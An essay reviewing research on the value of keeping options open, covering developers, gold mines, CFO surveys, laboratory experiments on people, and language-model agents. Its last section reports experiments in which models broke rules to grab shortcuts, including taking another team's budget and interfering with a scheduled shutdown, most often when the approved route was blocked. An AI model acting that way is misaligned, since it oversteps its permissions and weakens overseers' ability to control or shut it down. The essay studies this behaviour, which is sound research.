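In *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009) studied 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. They estimated how the chance that a developer would start building in a given month depended on local prices, interest rates and the volatility of returns on condominiums. A one-standard-deviation increase in volatility reduced that chance by 13%, about as much as a 9% fall in prices.

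Bulan and colleagues looked at competition to find out whether developers simply disliked risk. Having more building sites nearby gives a risk-averse developer no obvious reason to dislike risk less. But if rivals might build first, the option to wait is worth less, so volatility should matter less too.

The results fitted this prediction. For projects with the average number of potential competitors (23 within a kilometre over the next four years), higher volatility reduced building by 13%. With 50% more competitors, the reduction was only 9%. For the 5% of projects with the most competitors, local volatility had almost no effect. Competition had no clear effect of its own, so it seems to have mattered only by reducing the value of waiting.

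Developers were also more likely to build when prices were falling quickly, after allowing for the price level. This is consistent with a theory in which each developer rushes to finish before the market gets worse. The data cover only completed buildings, so they can't show how often uncertainty stopped a project altogether.

Other evidence is more mixed. Bulan and colleagues cite a study by Cunningham that found a similar effect in Seattle, where higher volatility reduced development by 11%. They also cite work by Bell and Campa on the chemical industry, where volatile exchange rates discouraged new factories but volatile demand and input prices made little difference. Quigg, whom they also cite, estimated that the option to wait made up about 6% of the value of undeveloped industrial land in Seattle, so buyers do seem to pay for flexibility, but not much.

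Slade (2018) found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment at many copper mines and lowered the copper price at which their owners would go ahead, the opposite of the usual prediction. This may be because big projects take a long time to build. An owner who waits for high prices may miss them, while one who starts early can still stop if prices fall. In that case, starting work creates an option, as it does for a pharmaceutical company that pays for early research.

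### Gold mines that stay open, or stay shut

Mine owners also have to decide when to stop. Moel and Tufano (1999) followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 in *When are real options exercised?*, a draft of a paper they published in 2002. They tested the prediction that an owner will leave a mine as it is, open or closed, over a wide range of gold prices.

As the gold price fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. Moel and Tufano used a statistical model to estimate how a mine's chance of being open depended on whether it had been open the year before.

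| Mine | Chance of being open if it was open last year | Chance of being open if it was closed last year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.5% | 16.0% |
| Gold price $10 an ounce higher | 92.8% | 18.3% |
| Variable costs one standard deviation higher | 84.1% | 8.5% |
| Fixed costs one standard deviation higher | 97.5% | 34.0% |

The last row is the most relevant to holding costs. Moel and Tufano had no figures for the upkeep of a closed mine, so they used fixed costs as a rough substitute. Where those costs were high, owners were more likely to keep their mines running than to pay for idle mines they might reopen.

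More volatile gold prices also made owners slower to close a mine. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility raised the chance that an open mine would stay open from 91.5% to 94.0%. Higher volatility also seemed to make owners slower to reopen closed mines, but that effect wasn't statistically significant. Only 10 mines in the sample reopened for economic reasons, so there was little evidence.

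Some of the closed mines may not have been real options, because their owners never intended to reopen them. In the United States, an owner who declares a mine abandoned apparently has to restore the land, so owners have a reason to call it temporarily closed instead. This would make owners look more committed to the status quo than they were. But when Moel and Tufano removed 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years, they got similar results.

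### The option to give up

Real options theory assumes that a firm will abandon a project when the news is bad enough. Moel and Tufano found signs that this decision depends on the owner as well as the project. In one version of their model, a mine that was open the year before had a 65% chance of staying open if its owner had several mines, but a 37% chance if it was the owner's only mine. Owners with several mines were also more likely to keep a mine open if their other mines had low costs.

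Companies could have a good reason for this if their mines shared equipment, because closing one might make the others more expensive to run. But mines in other states or provinces had about as much influence as those nearby, which makes this explanation less likely. Moel and Tufano suspect the pattern has more to do with how companies allocate money internally. Managers generally don't want to lay off workers, and a profitable company can hide a loss-making mine for longer. The evidence is weaker when the model allows for lasting differences between firms, and it doesn't show that any particular mine should have closed.

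We can calculate how much a reluctance to give up reduces an option's value. Suppose a firm can spend $10 million on a trial that has a 30% chance of a good result. After a good result, another $40 million would create a business worth $100 million. After a bad result, the business would be worthless.

If the firm always stops after a bad result, the trial is worth 0.3 × 60 − 10 = $8 million. Now let *q* be the chance that it carries on regardless and wastes the $40 million. The trial is then worth

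8 − 0.7 × 40*q* = 8 − 28*q*

million dollars, so the firm shouldn't start the trial if *q* is above about 29%. An analyst who assumes that the firm will always give up at the right time will overvalue the trial, and a firm that starts many such projects may lose money on most of them. A bounded agent that can't trust itself to stop should therefore pay less for options that require it to stop.

### What finance chiefs say they do

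If firms respond to option value, we might expect their managers to calculate it. Graham and Harvey (2001) surveyed 392 chief financial officers (CFOs) about how they make decisions for *The theory and practice of corporate finance*. A shorter version, *How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?*, reports that about 75% always or almost always used net present value, and more than a quarter said the same of real options. The figure for real options surprised the researchers because the method was fairly new and can get very complicated.

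The true figure was probably lower. Only about 9% of the surveyed companies replied, and Graham and Harvey could not check whether CFOs did what they said. They suspected that most companies used real options to think about strategy rather than to calculate values.

Later surveys found fewer users. *The Use of Real Options Theory in Scandinavia's Largest Companies* (Horn, Kjærland and colleagues, 2015) cites surveys by Block, who found that 14.3% of American companies used real options, and by Baker, Dutta and Saadi, who found 16.8% in Canada. In its own survey of 384 CFOs in Norway, Denmark and Sweden, only 23 companies (6%) used the method, and none used it as their main technique.

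These surveys used different questions and covered different kinds of companies, so they don't show that real options became less popular. Horn and colleagues point out that the Scandinavian companies were smaller than Block's and spent less on research. Among the Scandinavian companies, the method was most common where the theory seems most useful. Seven of the 29 energy companies used it, compared with one of the 54 retailers and wholesalers. Among companies that spent more than 8% of revenue on research and development, 20% used it.

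In the Scandinavian survey, 70% of CFOs were not familiar with real options analysis. One read about it after receiving the questionnaire and decided it would be very useful to the company. Among CFOs who did know the method, the main obstacle to using it was its complexity. In 2001, two of its supporters had predicted that it would become the central approach to investment decisions within ten years.

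### Acting on a theory without knowing it

A firm can do roughly what the theory recommends without calculating an option's value. The surveys therefore don't necessarily conflict with the evidence from drilling, building and mining.

*Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting* (McDonald, 1998) examines how well a simple rule can perform. Many firms require a much higher return from a project than it costs them to raise the money, and they often use the same required return, or hurdle rate, for projects with very different risks. In a 1987 survey that McDonald cites, 94% of the firms that replied used one discount rate for every project, and 23% used a rate above 19%. Textbooks treat this as a mistake, but a high hurdle rate also makes a firm wait to invest, as real options theory recommends.

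McDonald's calculations use the model he developed with Siegel. In the table below, the safe interest rate is 8%, volatility is 30% and the project is currently worth exactly what it costs. The project's income isn't expected to grow, so a higher discount rate means the firm gives up more income by waiting. The first three columns come from McDonald. The last column applies one of his example rules, which is to invest whenever a project is worth 1.5 times its cost.

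| Project's discount rate | Best time to invest | Range that keeps at least 90% of the option's value | Value kept by always investing at 1.5 times cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.96 times cost | 1.91 to 5.52 times | 71% |
| 12% | 1.63 times cost | 1.35 to 2.12 times | 98% |
| 20% | 1.32 times cost | 1.19 to 1.53 times | 93% |

The fixed rule does well in all three cases, even though the best threshold varies widely. A firm following the plain net present value rule would invest immediately and earn nothing, so it would capture none of the option's value. McDonald concludes that the simple rules he tested generally capture at least half of the option's value, and often as much as 90%.

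Bounded agents can therefore get most of the benefit of flexibility with very little deliberation. McDonald also found that waiting too long usually loses less than investing too soon. With a discount rate of 12%, for example, a firm loses 10% of the option's value if it invests when the project's value is 1.35 times its cost, which is 0.28 below the best threshold. To lose as much by waiting, it would have to invest at 0.49 above the threshold. In this model, an agent that is unsure when to act should lean towards waiting, although the Oklahoma gas companies mostly erred by acting too soon.

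McDonald did not explain how firms find good rules, and a fixed rule can't account for Kellogg's result that drilling responds to changes in volatility. But firms can adjust their rules without using option formulas. A survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (2026) found that about half of organisations change their hurdle rates in response to volatile markets, geopolitical risks or new regulation. These changes fit the theory, though a manager who simply dislikes risk might do the same.

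Precise calculations may not help these firms much anyway. In *Presidential Address*, Graham (2022) reports that surveyed CFOs considered their companies' internal forecasts reliable only two years ahead, and that the forecasts were also badly calibrated. An option formula can't give a precise answer if the firm has to guess the inputs. In *The Role of Real Options in Capital Budgeting*, McDonald (2006) reviews the wider evidence and judges that much of it suggests managers and investors take account of real options implicitly.

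### Keeping money in reserve

A firm can also keep its options open by holding spare cash or borrowing less than it could. Unlike the right to drill a particular plot, money can pay for opportunities that nobody has thought of yet. It is the closest thing firms have to the general-purpose resources in Bostrom's argument.

Graham and Harvey found that when CFOs decided how much to borrow, their main aim was to preserve financial flexibility, which mattered more to them than minimising the overall cost of raising money. This often meant protecting their credit rating so that the company could borrow again when it needed to.

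Keeping spare borrowing capacity costs a company money, because it gives up the tax deduction it could usually take for interest on the extra debt. Suppose a company could borrow another $100 million at 6% and pay the money out to its shareholders. At a tax rate of 21%, this would cut its tax bill by $1.26 million a year. If there is a 5% chance each year that the company will urgently need the $100 million and have no other way to raise it, keeping the capacity is worthwhile only if the money would then be worth at least $25.2 million more than it cost to borrow. This ignores other effects of debt, such as a higher risk of bankruptcy.

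Borrowing less also gives managers more freedom, which shareholders may not want. Graham and Harvey describe an argument by the economist Michael Jensen that managers of mature companies with plenty of spare cash tend to invest too much. Debt can prevent this because the company has to spend some of that cash on interest. Like the smoker who throws away the packet, shareholders may be better off if the company has fewer options.

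Suppose managers have $100 million to spare. They have a 20% chance of finding a project that turns it into $150 million, and otherwise they can return the money to shareholders. If they always return unused money, the reserve gains shareholders $10 million on average. But if they instead spend it on projects worth only $80 million, the reserve loses shareholders 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = $6 million on average. Whether a reserve benefits shareholders can therefore depend on who controls it.

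Graham and Harvey's results partly fit Jensen's argument. Companies with a lot of debt were more likely to use net present value and similar methods, which suggests that they chose projects more carefully. But the survey can't show that the debt made them do so.

### What markets select for

Competition may explain how firms act on option value without calculating it. McDonald reasoned that firms that ignore their options should be less profitable on average than firms that somehow account for them. The less profitable firms may then shrink, go bankrupt or copy their rivals, until most of the remaining firms follow good rules that their managers could not justify.

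The more a bad rule slows a firm's growth, the stronger this pressure is. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 5% a year while the other's badly timed investments hold it to 4.9%, the second will still be 95% as large as the first after 50 years. If they hold it to 3%, it will be only 38% as large.

Markets should therefore be much better at removing firms that lose a large share of their options' value than at correcting small errors. Drilling an average gas well slightly too early lost a company about 1% of the profit, and many other differences between companies will matter more. Firms can keep making even large errors if they are sheltered from competition or make enough money elsewhere, as some owners of loss-making mines did.

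Markets also select for profit rather than flexibility, so they favour waiting only when it is profitable. In the parts of Vancouver with the most rivals, developers hardly waited at all when prices became more volatile. If competition simply favoured firms that kept their options open, we would expect more waiting there.

We can expect similar behaviour from other agents only if they face similar conditions. Oil companies drill many wells, soon find out how much each one produces and can watch their neighbours. An agent that decides only once, or learns the result decades later, gets no such help. Similarly, rewarding an AI system for good timing on thousands of short tasks might teach it useful rules for those tasks, but would give us much less evidence about how it would handle options that last for years.

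We also learn little from firms about agents with unusual goals. The power-seeking argument is meant to apply to agents with almost any goal, but a firm that doesn't care about money is unlikely to stay in business for long. Evidence from firms therefore supports the claim that bounded agents can respond sensibly to the value of options, but it can't show how much an agent that wants something other than profit would give up to keep its options open.

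## Do people overpay for open options or close them?

Researchers who study gas wells have to estimate what a company's options were worth. Laboratory experimenters can set the value themselves, so they can tell when someone pays too much for an option or gives it up too soon. People make both mistakes, and sometimes pay to have an option taken away.

### Doors that shrink

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) tested how much people will give up to stop an option from disappearing. Players of their computer game could enter three rooms, each with its own door. Every click inside a room paid a random amount, usually a few cents. Players had 100 clicks, and moving to another room used one of them. In one version the doors were permanent. In the other, a door shrank a little with every click the player made elsewhere and vanished after 15 such clicks. Clicking on a door before it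 vanished restored it to full size.

In the first experiment, which had 157 players, all three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, so the best strategy was to pick any room and stay there. Players didn't know this, so they had good reason to look around. They switched rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.7 times when the doors could vanish. Compared with the best strategy, players with permanent doors gave up 8% of their earnings and players with vanishing doors gave up 14%, or about 40 cents.

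A player can keep all three doors open to the end by switching rooms about every seven clicks, or about 14 times in total. Players with vanishing doors switched more often than that on average. Some of this switching was a sensible way to learn about the rooms. But even in the last ten clicks, when there was almost no time left to use another room, these players switched 1.3 times on average, compared with 0.75 times for players with permanent doors.

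Shin and Ariely then ran a 50-click version with 105 players to see whether better information would stop the extra switching. Some players practised first, and others learned in advance that all the rooms paid the same on average. Both groups switched less than players with no information, but the threat of losing a door had about the same effect on everyone. A few players left a room, clicked once in another and came straight back. With rooms that paid 6 cents a click, this meant giving up 12 cents to see one more payment.

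The third experiment charged some of its 86 players 3 cents per switch, on top of the lost click. Shin and Ariely emphasise that the threat of losing doors mattered more than the fee. But average switching was 38% lower with the fee (6.65 switches, down from 10.8), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They say the fee doubled the price of a switch, but their list of payments puts the value of a click in this experiment at 10 cents, so the fee would have raised the price by only 30%. If so, these players may have been quite sensitive to price.

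The last experiment tested why people protect doors. Some of its 91 players could bring back a vanished door by pressing a button, which was free for some of them. Players with a free button lost nothing when a door vanished, so keeping doors from vanishing had no option value for them.

| What happens to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stay open | 6.1 |
| They vanish, but the player can bring them back for free | 10.4 |
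| They vanish, but the player can bring them back for 6 cents | 13.0 |
| They vanish, but the player can bring them back for 30 cents | 12.1 |
| They vanish permanently | 12.8 |

Players with the free button still switched far more than players with permanent doors. Shin and Ariely conclude that people switch mainly because they dislike watching an option disappear, and less because they want flexibility. The free button appeared to remove about a third of the extra switching, so flexibility may have played some part. The experiment split 91 players into five groups, which is too few to determine how large that part was.

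Other researchers have found the same basic effect. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people 300 clicks to use on nine doors with rooms behind them. When all the rooms were equally good and the doors could vanish, players typically still had four to six doors open at the end. When the rooms differed and averaged 1, 3 or 5 points a click, players kept only one to three doors open.

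Looking around is well worth it when rooms differ this much. A player who spends 30 clicks finding a 5-point room without earning anything still finishes with 1,350 points, compared with about 900 on average for staying in the first room. People were therefore willing to let an option go once they could see it was worse. They kept too many options open when the rooms were hard to tell apart, which is also when having several was worth least.

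In *Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014), 63 students played a similar game in three imaginary casinos. They were told that one casino's slot machines paid less the longer a player stayed, another's paid more, and the third's paid the same. In fact, all three casinos worked the same way.

In the casino with supposedly steady machines, students switched rooms an average of 5.5 times when the rooms were permanent and 8.9 times when neglected rooms would close. The extra switching cost them about 4% of their earnings. The threat of closure had a much larger effect where students expected machines to run down. This makes sense, because someone whose current option is getting worse will soon need another. Neth and colleagues compare these students to animals that use up one patch of food and have to move to the next. Such an animal should keep track of other patches,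 but someone whose current option improves with practice, such as a violin student, may do better to ignore the alternatives.

### The right to choose

People may also pay for an option because they like making the choice themselves. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), participants could keep or hand over control of a project that affected both their own earnings and another person's. Most valued control at more than it could add to their earnings.

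Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, looked for the same preference in a simpler task. Fifty people guessed which of two shapes would win them £10 or, in other rounds, save them from losing £10. The results were random, so their guesses were right half the time. They could instead let a computerised adviser guess for them, after seeing its success rate and fee. In the rounds with prizes, for example, they would win an average of £8 a guess by using a free adviser with an 80% success rate, compared with £5 by guessing themselves.

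Half of the advisers were worth using, but participants used an adviser only 29% of the time. They turned down almost half of the good advisers and accepted only about 5% of the bad ones. These choices lost them about £0.70 per guess on average. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked participants how accurate they thought their own guesses were and found that overconfidence didn't explain the result. Participants also seemed to know that they were giving up money.

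The preference was equally strong whether participants stood to gain or lose money. In another experiment, however, Meemann's *On the economic value of decision rights* found that it varied with whether participants faced gains or losses, the size of the stakes, and the amount of risk. We therefore can't treat the preference as a fixed premium that people will pay for any choice.

A more recent experiment separates the pleasure of choosing from its usefulness. If you like two gambles equally, your prospects are the same whoever picks between them, so anything you would pay to pick for yourself is a payment for choosing itself. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) first found two lotteries that each of their 1,422 participants liked about equally, then measured how much each participant would pay to choose between them instead of leaving the choice to someone else.

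| Attitude to choosing | Share of participants | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would not pay either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay to let someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

On average, participants valued the right to choose at about 5% of the lottery's expected value. This average fell by half when a coin toss, rather than another person, would otherwise make the choice. People may therefore have been paying in good part to stop someone else from deciding for them. Freundt and colleagues got similar results from university students in a laboratory. They also found that uncertainty about which lottery a participant preferred was too small to explain the payments.

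People can be more likely to pick something when it comes with an alternative, even a clearly worse one. *The lure of choice* (Bown, 2006) reports ten experiments on this effect with 2,426 participants. According to *Replicating the "lure of choice" phenomenon* (Savage, 2024), an influential 2003 paper by Bown and two colleagues had found the effect for night clubs, savings accounts and casino games. Nobody had directly repeated those experiments by 2024, when Savage approved a plan to do so with about 1,000 people.

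Going where there is more choice is usually sensible, because people rarely know in advance that the extra item will be useless. In Bown's experiments, participants could tell the extra item was useless, but many seem to have followed the usual rule anyway.

Even a useful option can make its holder less happy. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, studied photography students choosing which of their prints to keep. Students who could change their minds later liked their prints less than students who couldn't. The students had not expected this, and most participants in a further study wanted to be able to change their minds. Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people normally come to like what they have chosen, but less so while they can still change it.

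People fail to foresee that keeping an option open can make them enjoy what they have less. Suppose one student in ten would swap prints and enjoy the new one 3 points more on a ten-point scale, but being able to swap takes half a point off everyone's enjoyment. On average, the right to swap then adds 0.3 points and takes away 0.5, a net loss of 0.2. Choosing in the first place seems to have the opposite effect. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite several studies in which people valued things they had chosen more than identical things that someone else had chosen for them.

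### Learning to wait

People with an option to invest tend to use it too early. In 2009, the economists Ryan Oprea, Daniel Friedman and Steven Anderson published *Learning to Wait*, a laboratory experiment in which players watched the value of an investment rise and fall at random and decided when to pay a fixed cost for it. The opportunity could also expire at any moment, as if a rival had taken it. The researchers varied how quickly the value moved and how likely the opportunity was to expire, which made waiting much more valuable in some versions than in others.

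When waiting was worth little, players invested close to the best moment. When it was worth more, they waited longer, as the theory recommends, but not long enough. The gas companies in Oklahoma also responded in the right direction but by too little. With practice, players moved closer to the best threshold.

We can estimate the cost of this kind of impatience using the earlier example of a project that costs $100, is worth $100 today and is best delayed until it is worth $200.

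| Value at which the player invests | Share of the option's value the player keeps |
|---|---|
| $110 | 33% |
| $120 | 56% |
| $150 | 89% |
| $180 | 99% |
| $200 | 100% |

A very impatient player can gain a lot by waiting slightly longer, but a player who already waits until $150 can gain little more. Practice should therefore correct the worst errors first. It may never correct the small ones, because a player would need to see a great many investments to notice a 1% difference.

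### Paying to lose access

Savings accounts offer a test of whether people will give up an option on purpose. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin described a trial in which a Philippine bank offered a random group of its customers an account that would lock their money away until a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so anyone who opened it gave up access to their money without being paid to do so.

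An ideal agent would have turned the offer down, but a substantial minority of customers accepted. A year later, customers who had received the offer had saved more on average than those who hadn't. Women whose survey answers suggested that they were more impatient about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account. This fits the explanation that they were guarding against temptation, but it doesn't rule out others, such as wanting an excuse to refuse relatives who ask for money.

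Whether a saver should lock money away depends on how likely they are to need it and how likely they are to waste it. Suppose a saver has a 30% chance of spending $100 on something they will later think was worth only $60. They also have a 5% chance of an emergency in which having the $100 available would save them another $200. Locking the money away prevents an average loss of $12 and causes an average loss of $10, so it is just worth doing. If the chance of an emergency were 7%, locking the money away would cause an average loss of $14, and the saver should keep it accessible.

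Deadlines also remove an option, because they stop people from putting off a task. In an influential 2002 paper, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people hired as proofreaders did better work when they had to meet evenly spaced deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the experiment in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three original measures of performance. Evenly spaced deadlines did not stand out as a remedy for procrastination.

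This weakens the evidence that people benefit from losing the option to delay. It affects the evidence from the savings accounts much less, because customers opened those voluntarily. People who choose to give up an option may know that they would misuse it, whereas an experimenter who removes the option for everyone also takes it from people who would not have misused it.

### Long menus

People might also want fewer options because choosing among them is hard work. Psychologists call it "choice overload" when a larger selection makes people less satisfied or less likely to choose anything. Some early experiments found large effects.

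In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments. According to Research Live's *New frontiers*, the experiments had 5,036 participants in total, and the average effect of offering more choices was effectively zero. *Too many choices?* (2010), a news report on the study, is slightly more positive, reporting that consumers generally respond well to having many choices. Neither summary supports a general rule that having many choices puts people off.

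Results varied widely around that average, though. A larger selection led people to buy more in some experiments and less in others. The imaginary phone customers from earlier show how opposite effects can cancel out. When the menu grows from six plans to 40, a customer who reads every plan loses about $22, while one who stops at the first good plan gains about $5. If 19% of customers read every plan and the rest stop at the first good one, the average effect is about zero, even though the longer menu affects every customer.

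Five years later, Alexander Chernev and colleagues analysed 53 experiments to try to work out what separates the two kinds of result. They identified four things that make a large selection more of a burden. Overload is more likely when the task is difficult, for example because there is little time to decide, and when the set of items is complicated, with none clearly best. It is also more likely when people don't know what they like, and when they have to pick something rather than just look around.

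At least three of these four conditions make choosing more work, so the pattern looks like a response to the effort of deliberating. It fits Ortoleva's agent, which likes the options on a menu but dislikes thinking about them, better than it fits a general dislike of choice. But Chernev and colleagues found the four conditions by comparing experiments that other people had designed for other purposes. Experiments that differ in one condition often differ in others too, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied all four.

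### Taste, price or rule of thumb

People may keep options open partly because they like having them, but that can't be the whole explanation. *Substance use and the value of control* (Giovanni and Liljeholm, 2026) cites experiments in which several kinds of animal preferred a free choice to a forced one, and suggests that this preference may have helped their ancestors survive. However, more than a quarter of Freundt and colleagues' participants would pay to avoid choosing. Liking options also doesn't explain why players protected doors that they could have brought back for free.

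The best evidence that people seek options even when they aren't at risk of losing any comes from a 2023 study of the game *Little Alchemy 2* by Franziska Brändle and colleagues. Players combine elements such as earth and water to create new ones. Ten elements can form 55 pairs, counting an element paired with itself, and 100 can form 5,050, so trying every pair becomes impractical.

Brändle and colleagues found that players tended to choose elements that seemed likely to lead to many further combinations. They describe this as seeking empowerment, a term from information theory for how much an agent's actions can influence its future. Players also favoured elements they had rarely used, but this preference alone explained their choices less well.

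This shows that people can recognise which options lead to more options and that they act on it. But discovering new elements is the aim of the game, so an element that leads to many others helps players achieve it. Elements also don't run out or need upkeep. The players had no reason to refuse an option, so we can't infer from the result what they would have given up for one.

When keeping options open has a downside, people usually respond in the right direction. Players let inferior doors close, planned for machines that would run down, and waited longer to invest when waiting was worth more. A simple love of options would not explain how much they adjusted. Still, they protected worthless doors, turned down good advisers and invested too early, which careful calculation would have prevented.

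A rule of thumb, such as acting on whatever is about to disappear, could account for both the adjustments and the mistakes. In the door game, a player following this rule would visit a shrinking door, which keeps an option open. In the investment game, the player would invest before the opportunity expires, which uses an option up. People would then keep too many options open in the first game and too few in the second. This is a conjecture, since no experiment here tested both games on the same people, but it would explain these opposite errors better than a taste for options does.

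The two errors may also differ in how easily people unlearn them. Investors improved with practice, while Shin and Ariely's players still reacted to the threat of losing doors after 100 practice clicks and up to 100 paid ones. Investing much too early can lose half of an option's value, which a player may notice after a few rounds. A needless switch between rooms loses only a few cents out of several dollars, and the player immediately sees the door return to full size.

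## Do AI systems keep their options open?

AI systems occasionally break a rule to keep something useful. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models a series of office computing tasks. Each task offered a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with a scheduled shutdown, and most versions of the tasks had a rule against it. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

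Nobody told these models to seek options, but engineers have built other agents to do so. This work gives us a way to measure option-seeking, though the behaviour of those agents is not evidence about agents with other goals.

### Agents built to seek options

In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. Imagine an agent sending a message to an observer who can see only where the agent ends up. Its empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that it could send through its choice of actions. In symbols, the empowerment of state *s* is

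max Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s′*|*a*) log₂[*p*(*s′*|*a*)/*p*(*s′*)]

where the sum covers every sequence of actions *a* and every later state *s′*. The chance that *a* leads to *s′* is *p*(*s′*|*a*), and *p*(*s′*) is the overall chance of ending in *s′*. The maximum is over *p*(*a*), the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot that can enter any of eight rooms has three bits of empowerment. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. Two switches that each open a different door give one bit, but only 0.53 bits if each opens the wrong door one time in ten. A roulette wheel has 37 possible results, but a player has no empowerment over where the ball lands because bets don't affect it.

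Unlike POWER, empowerment doesn't involve goals or rewards. The table compares the two measures for a very patient agent that can move directly to any of several lasting states.

| Lasting states within reach | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 10.0 bits |

Going from 100 states to 200 adds as much empowerment as going from one to two, but it adds only 0.005 to POWER. An agent built to maximise empowerment would therefore keep collecting options long after extra options had stopped being much use to an agent with an ordinary goal.

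Engineers can also build an agent to increase someone else's options. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes helpers that didn't know what another agent wanted and were rewarded for the variety of states it could reach. In one simulated world, the other agent wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. Across three environments, these helpers did about as well as agents trained directly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

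But the helper was rewarded only for options, so it gave up nothing it valued by pursuing them. Its behaviour therefore can't show what an agent with another goal would give up for them.

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much influence language models have in practice. They replaced the maximum in the empowerment formula with the actions a model actually takes, and estimated the result from records of its behaviour. In most of their tests, models with more of this "effective empowerment" also scored higher on their tasks.

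In one test, an agent had to log in to a shop's administration pages before it could do its work. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 attempts. Entering valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with about −0.09 for invalid ones. The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment can't. Song and colleagues suggest that developers could use jumps in the estimate to notice when an agent gains access to something important.

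Confusion can also raise a model's score without giving it more influence. In a customer-service test, small models tried to use tools they had invented, and the variety of error messages they received raised their scores. And a high score doesn't show that a model was seeking options. GPT-4o needed to log in to do its work, so it would have done so even if it didn't value having more choices afterwards.

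### Language models in a discovery game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested whether language models look for options without being told to. It used the game *Little Alchemy 2*, in which Brändle and colleagues had found that people favour elements likely to lead to many others. For example, the element "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

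Each model and each person had 500 moves. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 discovered 9 and 25 elements on average, GPT-4o discovered 35 and OpenAI's o1 discovered 177. People discovered 42. Pan and colleagues estimated how much each player's choices depended on an element's empowerment and how much on uncertainty, meaning how rarely the player had used the element. Empowerment had almost no influence on the choices of GPT-4o and the Llama models, but it influenced o1 more than it influenced people.

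To find out why, the researchers examined the larger Llama model, which processes its input in 80 layers. The signals that best predicted its choice appeared in layer 1 and those for uncertainty in layer 2, but the strongest signal for empowerment appeared only in layer 72. They conclude that the model chooses a move before working out where it might lead. o1 may have done better because it reasons at length before answering, but the researchers couldn't examine it in the same way.

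All four models date from 2024 and are now outdated. The result suggests that later systems may also need to reason before they can recognise a valuable option. As with the human players, it doesn't show how much a model would give up for such an option, because every move used one of the 500 available, whichever elements the model chose.

More recent agents still tend to settle on an action early. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers stopped agents at various points in their reasoning and made them choose an action. The preferred action typically became final about halfway through, after changing six times on average. In the first tenth of the reasoning, it had a 13% chance of changing by the next check, compared with 2% in the last tenth.

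Committing early doesn't have to do much harm. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compared telling agents to commit to a strategy with adding irrelevant text of the same length. Agents told to commit behaved more consistently, with no significant change in accuracy. They still reliably answered 88 of the 89 questions that they had reliably answered correctly without any added text. For these questions, being able to change strategy was apparently worth little.

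### When a rule blocks the task

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues come closer to testing whether AI systems will give something up to keep their options open. In their tasks, an agent could break a rule to take a shortcut that might secure more money, computing time or a longer lifetime for the machine it was using. They ran each version of the tasks 210 times, changing one condition at a time. They report most results as differences in rates, and the counts below are calculated from those differences.

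| Is the shortcut allowed? | Other conditions | Runs in which the model took it |
|---|---|---|
| No | Approved route works | 4 (1.9%) |
| No | Approved route works, and success is critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| The rule is vague | Approved route works | 14 (6.7%) |
| Yes | Approved route works | 17 (8.1%) |
| Yes | Approved route works, and the shortcut is useless for the task | 1 (0.5%) |
| No | Approved route is blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

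The models took the shortcut about four times as often when it was allowed. Need had a larger effect than permission. When the models couldn't finish the task any other way, they broke the rule about nine times as often as in the basic version.

The AI systems almost never took a shortcut that was useless for the task, even when they had permission. This is some of the best evidence that they weren't collecting options for their own sake. It isn't conclusive, because those shortcuts may not have preserved any other options worth having.

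Describing success as critical made no difference, although a model that carefully weighed benefits against drawbacks would have been more willing to break a rule when success mattered more. With only four cases in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the models seem to have reacted to obstacles rather than weighed their options this way. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 83 cases where the records clearly showed that the model took a shortcut to complete the task, and found that it had tried the approved route first in 74.

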